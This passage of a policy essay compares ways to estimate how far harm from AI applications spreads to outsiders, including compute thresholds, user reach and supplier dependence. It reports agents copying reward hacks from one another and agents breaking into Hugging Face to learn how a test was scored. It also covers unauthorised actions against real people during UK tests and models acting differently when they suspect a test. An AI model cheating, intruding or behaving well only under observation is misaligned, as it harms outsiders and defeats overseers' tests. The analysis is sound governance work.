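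Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to stay honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

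Using the 44 per cent as *q* in Nagaraj and Lee's formula overestimates the spread. With six neighbours, β would be about 2.6, and the predicted outbreak would reach 91 per cent of the network, three times what Vaid observed. The main reason is that *q* is the chance of transmission across one link, whereas many of the agents behind the 44 per cent may have had several cheating neighbours. The 44 per cent may also partly reflect the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its neighbours too. In addition, a quarter of the agents could not pass cheating on because they always stayed honest, and the experiment stopped after a few rounds.

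The cheating rate also varied widely with the circumstances. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The networks all used one OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used different tasks and found a different ranking of models. Agents copied a cheat between 0 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the source of the cheat and the number of examples. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied. When Hu and colleagues passed work along a chain of agents, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating,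 but it persisted in some chains when the tasks were hard.

### From the laboratory to the hospitals

A transmission rate may change when the same agents are connected differently. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages that spread ideas through a team of six agents. The messages worked best when the first agent could contact all the others. When it could contact only one, which then had to pass the idea on, few agents adopted it. A brief warning in their instructions made the agents almost immune. If a rate changes this much between two small teams in a laboratory, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a mixture of agents, people and firms.

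The difference could increase or reduce the spread of harm. An accountant might notice a strange instruction and stop it, and a supplier that phones about a late payment might reveal the fault within a day. But staff may approve payments in bulk without reading them, and an agent can make thousands of payments before anyone phones.

A more basic mismatch is that cheating spreads between agents because one agent copies another, while missed payments spread because suppliers run short of money or lose patience. So even a perfect measurement of copying would not show how many unpaid bills make a supplier stop delivering. Records of past late payments would be a better source, although suppliers might react differently to a fault that hit many hospitals at once.

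The experiments are more useful for deciding how to design the agent. They show that agents can pick up bad behaviour from work they are allowed to read, so the vendor should know whether agents at different hospitals can read one another's notes. If the agents have no way to affect one another, *c* is zero, so β is also zero whatever the value of *q*. The vendor can check the design to see whether the agents are isolated in this way, and can choose to keep them isolated. A fault in the model they share would still reach every hospital.

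### Reporting a range

The remaining uncertainty about the network is too large for a single estimate. Suppose 200 hospitals use the payment agent and it stops paying suppliers at every one. A supplier stops delivering when three of its customers are affected. If the hospitals' 10,000 payment relationships are spread evenly across the 5,000 suppliers, each supplier has two affected customers and none stop delivering. If the relationships are bunched in threes, 3,333 suppliers stop. The same failure could therefore stop no suppliers or two-thirds of them, depending only on which hospitals buy from which suppliers.

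Neither extreme is likely, so a more useful range would cover networks that could plausibly arise. The vendor could first specify the failure, for example that the agent stops paying at every hospital for a month. It could then vary the inputs it does not know and report each result together with its assumptions. The next table adds payment by hand to the earlier comparison between scattered users and users concentrated in one self-contained region. Either none of the hospitals goes back to paying by hand, or a random half do. The numbers are the suppliers that stop in the first round:

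| Hospitals using the agent | Scattered, none pay by hand | Scattered, half pay by hand | One region, none pay by hand | One region, half pay by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 351 | 58 | 500 | 473 |
| 200 | 1,611 | 351 | 1,000 | 945 |
| 400 | 4,164 | 1,611 | 2,000 | 1,891 |

Reporting only the figure of 1,611 for 200 scattered hospitals would hide how much the result depends on the network. If half the hospitals pay by hand, this prevents 78 per cent of the stoppages with 200 scattered users, but only about 5 per cent in the single region, because a typical supplier there still has five customers that are not paying. A vendor that offered manual payment as its main safeguard would need to know whether its users were scattered or concentrated in one region.

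The number of suppliers that stop also depends on how many non-paying customers each can tolerate. With 200 scattered users and no manual payments, 3,121 suppliers would stop if each could tolerate only one, and 604 would stop if each could tolerate three. This difference makes a survey of suppliers before launch worth its cost.

For inputs that nobody can estimate from data, Nagaraj and Lee similarly recommend asking experts for values, then testing how much the result changes when those values change. The vendor should not simply average the cells of the table, since that would treat every combination as equally likely. If experts think one network is more likely than another, the report can give their weights beside the full range of results.

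Some decisions do not require choosing between the networks. With 100 hospitals, no more than 500 suppliers stop in any of the four columns, so a regulator with an emergency fund large enough for 500 suppliers might limit the first release to 100 hospitals. That limit would not be completely safe, because the worst arrangement of 100 hospitals could stop 1,666 suppliers. The vendor could check for such an arrangement by asking those hospitals for their lists of suppliers before switching the agent on.

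## What do compute thresholds and capability tests say about spillover?

Before release, a vendor knows little about who will depend on its application, but the underlying AI model already exists and its developer can measure it. Much of AI law therefore relies on proxies for capability, which are measurable things that stand in for what the regulator wants to know, in this case spillover potential. The usual proxies are training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and capability test results.

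### Why capability might limit the harm

The argument for these proxies is that an application cannot do anything to outsiders that its model cannot do. A model that cannot find security flaws will not break into another company's computers, however carelessly somebody deploys it. A developer can also test what a model can do before anyone uses it. In a typical test of hacking ability, testers give the model a deliberately vulnerable system and the tools a real attacker would have, then count how often it gets in. They help it as much as they can, to find the limit of its ability. If it still fails, they infer that an application running on it would fail too.

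Compute is a cheaper stand-in for such tests. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, so a developer can roughly forecast how good a model will be before training it.

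However, capability limits only the harm that an application does by acting. In the hospital example, suppliers go unpaid because the payment agent does nothing. The damage from an outage depends on what people relied on the application for, and even a very simple program can be indispensable. Capability affects this damage only indirectly, since hospitals would not use a model for payments if it kept getting them wrong.

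### The European presumption

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can do many different tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that use it. This last condition is close to spillover, but the Act's main test for identifying models with systemic risk does not measure it.

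According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission must update this threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the text in force after the July 2026 amendments still has the original figure.

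The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it tells the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Objecting therefore does not delay the duties, which include testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

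When the European Commission designates a model itself, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* starts with the number of parameters, the training data and compute, and ends with numbers of users. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Autonomy and tool use are better clues to spillover than compute because they concern what the model can affect.

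The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, but by early December 2026 it had published neither a list nor a designation of its own. The system is new. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the panel of 60 scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model had only recently held its first meeting.

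Lawyers disagree about how much weight capability should carry. Hacker and colleagues read the Act as making high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient for classification, since otherwise a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk. They also object to defining these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. When a stronger model appears, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced, even though the same people still use it for the same things. If the payment agent ran on the older model, it would harm just as many suppliers after the stronger model's release as before.

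### California and New York

Two American states have chosen a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 identified developers by their spending on compute, but amendments made in 2026 introduced California's revenue test.

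New York's 2025 bill also covered cheaper models that learn by imitating a frontier model, a technique called distillation. This was meant to address a known weakness of compute thresholds, since a distilled model can be very capable for the compute used to train it.

California's SB 53 concerns the catastrophic risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. If the payment agent simply stopped and 60 patients died because wards ran out of drugs, the deaths would not fit this definition, because it, like the capability argument, covers a model's actions rather than its outages.

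### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter, used only to choose which models deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies. Few people defend compute as a measure of harm, and under this proposal capability tests and other evidence would determine what the developer has to do.

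Such a filter can tolerate many false alarms, because a later test can clear the models it wrongly flags. Misses are more serious, because nobody re-examines a model that the filter has let through.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker expects compute thresholds to miss many risks. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. She gives the example of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Llama took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of Falcon's roughly 4 × 10²⁴. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it tools or letting it compute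 for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 took about a tenth of that by November 2026. A model can now have the capabilities that worried legislators in 2024 and fall well below the threshold. Leading laboratories have since used far more compute, so a model can also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without being near the frontier. Hooker proposes adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

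The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six studies by outside experts in 2025 to help with these decisions. One examines compute thresholds and another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities. Many of the problems the series addresses "still lack a widely accepted solution", according to the editors' note in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025).

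Heim and Koessler's limited claim seems right. No other figure is available so early, and a regulator looking for the models most able to help with a cyber attack could reasonably start with those trained using the most compute. But this dispute is about how well compute predicts capability. Predicting spillover also requires inferring an application's effects from its model's capability, and that inference is weaker than the one from compute to capability.

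### One model, two hospital applications

Suppose the model that the hospital company licenses took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the European threshold, so the model's provider has the extra duties. The company builds two products on the model, a menu planner for hospital kitchens and the payment agent. If the menu planner fails at all 200 hospitals, the kitchens serve last week's menu. If the payment agent fails at all 200 and nobody pays by hand, 1,611 suppliers stop delivering.

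Both products have the same training compute and the same results on every test of the underlying model. Compute therefore can't distinguish between applications built on the same model. A regulator using compute to screen 30 hospital applications built on this model would have to flag all of them or none.

The proxy can also misrank applications that run on different models. The company might replace the licensed model with a small one that took 10²² operations to train and only reads invoices. That is a thousandth of the European threshold, and less than the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. But if the small model were good enough for 200 hospitals to rely on, its failure would stop the same 1,611 suppliers. Hacker and colleagues argue more generally that a compute threshold may overlook small systems deep inside critical infrastructure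 while catching large models that little depends on.

The European duties also do not pass from the model's provider to the hospital company. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The hospital company could use up to 10²⁵ operations to train the model on invoices without becoming a provider, which is far more than it would need. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, that cover the application itself. However, paying suppliers is not a listed use, and the rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027.

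Testing the finished application is more informative than testing the model alone, because the agent's behavior also depends on its permissions and instructions. The company could check whether the agent changes a supplier's bank details when it receives a forged invoice, but the company still would not learn which suppliers the hospitals share.

Capability matters for the payment agent in one respect, because a strong model might find a way around its restrictions. The list of permissions covers nearly everything the agent could do to outsiders if the model is weak. If a strong model gets around the restrictions, the list shows only what the company intended to allow.

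### Harm from simple systems

Hoffmann, whose study of incident reports supplied the COMPAS case, concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities. Many of the cases involve single-purpose systems far below any compute threshold, and some of these systems hurt people who had nothing to do with them. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which only listens for gunfire and alerts officers. An evaluation published in 2024 found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the previous number. Because these dispatches used up officers' time, officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number and were less likely to make an arrest when they got there.

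In Arkansas, a program that allocated hours of home care to disabled people miscalculated the needs of more than 19 per cent of them. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Such cases show that less powerful models also do harm. They do not establish how strongly a model's power correlates with harm, and Hoffmann does not calculate the correlation. The evidence is more than 200 incidents studied in depth and a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In the random sample, 89 incidents involved an error, malfunction or bias in the AI system. In 48 others, the reports gave too little detail to tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one to do harm, or to give the system a capability score.

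A count of incidents also doesn't account for how many systems are in use. If 1,000 simple systems cause 50 incidents and 10 powerful ones cause five, the simple systems account for ten times as many incidents, but a powerful one is ten times as likely to cause one. Simple systems have been in use for longer and in far greater numbers, so they would account for most of the incidents in a database even if capability were a strong predictor of harm.

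The database relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Hoffmann thinks it therefore includes too many cases of deliberate misuse, especially of generative AI, and too few of working systems quietly doing damage in the wrong setting, as ShotSpotter did. That bias probably makes capable models look worse than they are, so it is not an obvious reason to doubt the conclusion.

A more basic problem is that incident counts reflect how often harm happens, while spillover potential does not account for how likely that harm is. A model that could help cause a disaster adds nothing to the count if the disaster has not yet happened. Hoffmann's result is a good reason not to exempt simple systems from scrutiny, but a much weaker reason to ignore capability when the concern is a rare and very large event.

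### Three incidents in 2026

Three cases from July 2026 allow a rough check on the proxy. In each, a model affected or tried to affect outsiders while its developer or a government body was testing it or using it internally.

In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had been in contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack and obtained data from the company. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released,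 and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (quoted in Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). The models ran with their safety filters turned off, and neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the form that the institute tested (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

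The third case involved a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In October, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In July, Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to notice and report it.

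| Case | Main model | Effect on outsiders | Would a capability threshold have flagged the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unreleased OpenAI model | Agents broke in and obtained data | Almost certainly |
| UK test | Mythos 5 | Attempts against people and organisations failed | Almost certainly |
| Police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5 | False tip, marked as spam | Probably not |

The companies do not publish the training compute of these models, so the last column is a judgement. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's internal model were among the most capable models in existence. Haiku 4.5 was never a frontier model. Anthropic released it in October 2025 under a less strict safety standard than it applied to its larger models, based on tests of its ability to help with dangerous weapons. Its training compute might still exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case a compute threshold would have flagged a model that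 the tests did not.

This result is fairly favourable to the proxy, because a threshold would have picked out the models behind the two more serious incidents and missed only the one behind a nuisance. But the sample is tiny, and two of the incidents happened in hacking tests, for which testers choose the strongest models. The police tip also shows that a model needs very little ability to bother a stranger, since a web form and a false belief are enough.

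Capability also does not explain why one strong model attacked and another did not. The UK institute ran its test on several models, and one of them took nearly all the actions. When the institute replayed the scenario for an October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 had. A threshold that flags every frontier model would not have distinguished between these models.

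All three incidents required a connection to the outside world, and the testers could have known about that connection beforehand without a capability score. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access first among its changes. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Both responses limit what a model can reach, however capable it is.

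### Flagged but perhaps not covered

Even a model far above the threshold may fall outside the AI Act when it causes harm. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

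The exclusion seems to fit an unreleased model under test exactly, but the duty to notify can begin before release, as soon as a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. California's law is clearer on this point because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

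### When the model suspects a test

Capability tests also depend on the model behaving in the laboratory as it would elsewhere. In the UK institute's replay, the newer Claude models that attacked less also produced more statements that they were being tested. They may have been safer, or they may have attacked less because they were treating the scenario as a test. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack, so treating the scenario as a test does not explain its attacks.

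Suspicion of being tested is now very common among AI models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

Test results can be much less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Suppose the hospital company puts the payment agent through 1,000 trial runs and it never misdirects a payment on purpose. If the agent would behave the same way in real use, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. But if the agent behaved well in 960 of the runs because it suspected a test, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 7.2 per cent. This is a pessimistic case, since a model can suspect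 a test without changing its behaviour, and ordinary invoices may arouse less suspicion than a scenario designed to tempt it. Still, the company could not tell from the 1,000 clean runs how many were informative.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of what it can do than for tests of what it chooses to do. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whatever it suspected, but one that fails may have held back. Testers can therefore trust evidence that a model is dangerous more than evidence that it is harmless, and a vendor needs evidence of harmlessness to argue that an application cannot hurt outsiders. Even without deception, laboratory results are incomplete. A recital in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the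 market.

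## Do user numbers and dependence predict spillover better?

Reach and dependence are proxies for how much people use or need an application, whereas compute and capability describe a model. Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a model or application directly. Dependence is how much others rely on a supplier and how hard the supplier would be to replace. EU law uses reach for AI models and large online services, while financial regulators in the EU and the UK use dependence for technology suppliers.

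### Thresholds for reach

The European Commission can designate an AI model as having systemic risk, and one of the AI Act's criteria is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes that it does once the provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts, but the Act sets no threshold for it. Unlike the compute presumption, the business-user presumption applies to only one criterion, so a model with 10,000 business users is not automatically classified as having systemic risk.

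The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has a firmer threshold. The European Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU as "very large", which gives it extra duties. The figure is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5 per cent.

One chatbot, ChatGPT, has crossed that threshold. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The designation is based on that function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA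 Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the people who use it are only some of ChatGPT's users.

User numbers rose much faster than the Commission's procedure moved. OpenAI published averages of 11.2 million users for the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The Commission acted eleven months after that, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

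Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI must assess risks from what its service shows people, such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections and public security. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, and they may be right about harmful content. But the Digital Services Act's list of risks is a poor guide to how non-users would be affected if a widely used service stopped working.

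### Small biases and many users

In a 2025 Joint Research Centre study of reach, Röttger and colleagues explain why user numbers might matter for AI models. A chatbot influences what its users read and how they think about it. A slight political or cultural bias may do little to any one person, but the effects add up when millions of people use the same model. Suppose 20 million voters use a chatbot whose bias changes one in 1,000 of their votes. Those 20,000 votes could decide a close election, and the result would also affect people who never used the chatbot.

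This can happen even if the model is not advanced. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, but they write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

They propose that whoever offers a model to users should report three numbers to the regulator each month:

- registered users who send the model more than *N* requests through an app or website;
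- for services without registration, internet addresses that send more than *N* requests;
- users who make more than *N* requests through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

They don't set a value for *N*, but want it to be above one to exclude people who try a model only once. The API figure can seriously undercount users, because one API user may be a company with a million customers of its own. They therefore add the users that the company reports for its own product. This counts some people twice, which they think makes little difference. They reject public figures such as downloads because these do not show how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because people often do not know which model they are using.

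The thresholds are also undecided. Röttger and colleagues expect that providers would have to report once they had thousands of users, and that reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions. They suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds, because nobody knows the current user numbers well enough to be more exact.

In the hospital example, the model's supplier would see the payment agent's vendor as one API user. If five clerks at each of the 200 hospitals use the agent, the vendor has another 1,000 users, whom it might not have to report.

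### What the reach study leaves out

Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly. They exclude "indirect exposure", such as reading an article that a model wrote or being the subject of an automated decision. They also leave out the use of models in critical settings, such as hospitals and financial systems, and the effects of AI in general, such as those on the labour market.

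These exclusions remove most of what spillover means, since third parties are people who do not use the application. They would rule out the defendants whom COMPAS mislabelled and the car-rental customers whose bookings disappeared with PocketOS's database. The study also leaves out critical settings, where people urgently need the service and a common failure matters most. The newcomers on Freelancer.com who lost a way to stand out were not users either, and were hurt by a change in the market. The exclusions leave roughly the case of the biased chatbot, in which a great many small effects on users lead to harm to outsiders.

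The study has a good reason to exclude indirect exposure: almost everyone on the internet encounters the output of the major models, so counting it would give every large model nearly the same reach. Excluding critical settings is a choice of scope, and the study describes them as an alternative way to think about reach. Both exclusions make sense for a count of users, but they make the count unsuitable as an estimate of spillover.

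### How finance measures dependence

Financial firms rent much of their computing from a few companies, and regulators have begun to supervise those companies directly. Regulators call these companies "third parties", meaning suppliers rather than outsiders harmed by an application.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a prescriptive method with four criteria for calling a supplier critical:

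- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and size of the firms it serves;
- how important those firms are to the financial system;
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions;
- how hard the supplier would be to replace.

Supervisors apply the criteria in two steps. They first check suppliers against numerical thresholds, then look more closely at those that pass. Under the Commission's detailed rules of 2024, the first criterion requires a supplier to serve at least a tenth of the firms in some category, such as banks, and those firms must hold at least a tenth of the category's assets. The data come from the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm must keep. Supervisors began by collecting these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT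 third-party providers* (2025).

EU regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists.

The UK's method is looser and has no numerical threshold. Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Like the G-SIB score, this test is about what would happen if a failure occurred. The Treasury must consider how heavily essential activities rely on the services, and the number and type of firms that use them. A decision takes about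 six months from the regulators' recommendation.

The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on, so it may cover BlackRock's investment software but not its fund management.

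Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds. That may soon change. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that DORA was likely to reach specialist AI developers (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

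### Two hundred hospitals, counted two ways

The payment agent's 200 business users are 2 per cent of the AI Act's 10,000. If all 1,000 hospitals in the country bought the agent, it would still have only a tenth of the required number. (The threshold applies to the underlying model, which might reach 10,000 through other products, but then the menu planner that runs on it would be flagged too.)

A fifth of the country's hospitals would count as 2,000 basis points on a share-based score like the one for banks. The agent would also have passed DORA's one-tenth test for the number of customers when the hundredth hospital signed up.

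As with the bank score, the result depends on the denominator. The agent would score 4 basis points if the market were 500,000 businesses of all kinds, but 10,000 if it were the 200 hospitals in a region where all of them use it. A vendor that wanted to avoid designation would argue for the widest market it could.

Harm spreads through suppliers, which keep delivering if enough of their customers keep paying. This is a reason for the denominator to be the number of hospitals that buy from the same suppliers. That group is all 1,000 hospitals if the users are scattered across the country, but only the region's hospitals if the users are in a self-contained region.

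Even with the right denominator, a share is not enough to predict spillover. This table adds a country ten times as large, with 10,000 hospitals and 50,000 suppliers. The other assumptions are unchanged: users are scattered, the agent fails at all of them, and nobody pays by hand.

| Hospitals in the country | Hospitals using the agent | Share | Suppliers that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1,611 of 5,000 |
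| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 43 of 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 16,110 of 50,000 |

With 200 users in both countries, the failure stops 37 times as many suppliers in the small country as in the large one. The large country loses ten times as many suppliers as the small one if the share is 20 per cent in both. The share determines how likely each supplier is to stop, and the size of the market determines how many suppliers could stop. A regulator would want both numbers and also need to know how easily the hospitals could pay some other way.

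### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Early on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, and computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. According to CrowdStrike's own review, it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

The next day, Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Yet it disrupted airlines, banks, broadcasters, hospitals and emergency services in many countries. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. In England, the NHS reported that a problem with an appointment and records system had disrupted most family doctors' practices. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to the use of CrowdStrike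 by businesses that run many critical services.

The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The second figure is a much better indication of the trouble that followed.

The number of business users predicts spillover better than the number of machines. CrowdStrike reported more than 29,000 customers worldwide in early 2024, so a threshold of 10,000 business users in the EU might have included it, depending on how many of those customers were there. But the threshold would treat a company selling invoice templates to the same customers identically, even though its failure would probably do little harm to anyone else.

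American and United received the same update as Delta but recovered sooner. Delta said one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the huge number of changes after the shutdown. Delta's reliance on that tool explains its five days of cancellations better than the number of crashed computers does.

The harm was hard to measure even afterwards. In a 2025 study, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used internet scans to look for disrupted services at 2,232 American hospitals and found them at 759. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks ran its software.

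The CrowdStrike outage favours dependence over user numbers as a predictor, but it is one case, and it is famous because it did so much damage. It doesn't show how many equally indispensable products have failed without much effect on outsiders. It also counts somewhat against dependence as regulators measure it, because more than two years later CrowdStrike is on neither the DORA list nor the British one. Perhaps banks could replace it fairly easily, given time, or perhaps a register of the business functions each supplier supports is a poor way to find software that can stop every function without supporting any particular one.

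### What a vendor can know before launch

Before deployment, a vendor can partly judge one of the two parts of dependence, how easily users could replace the application. The payment agent's vendor knows that hospitals cannot go long without paying suppliers, and its contracts can require them to keep staff who can make the payments by hand. It is harder for the vendor to know how many hospitals will use the agent.

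Signed contracts give a minimum number of users. If the application will be built into an existing product, that product's customer count gives a rough maximum for the launch. The sales forecast lies between the two.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In a 2002 survey by Kenneth Kahn, companies reported that their new-product forecasts were 58 per cent accurate on average, and 40 per cent accurate for products new to the world. These figures predate the current generation of AI, and because the companies reported them themselves, they may overstate accuracy. Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta found in 2007 that customers' stated intentions to buy also predict sales less well for new products than for existing ones.

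Marketing researchers also fit curves to early sales and extend them. The standard method is named after Frank Bass, who conceded with two colleagues in 1990 that by the time there is enough data for a reliable estimate, it is too late to use the estimate for forecasting. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that such curves tend to underestimate the final size of the market, typically by around 20 per cent, because the estimate stays close to the number of people who have already bought.

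If 40 per cent accuracy means that the forecast of 200 hospitals could be wrong by 60 per cent either way, the true number might be anywhere from 80 to 320. Suppose also that 60 hospitals have signed before launch, and that the vendor already sells accounting software to 600, to which it could add the agent. With the users scattered and nobody paying by hand, a failure everywhere would have these effects in the first round:

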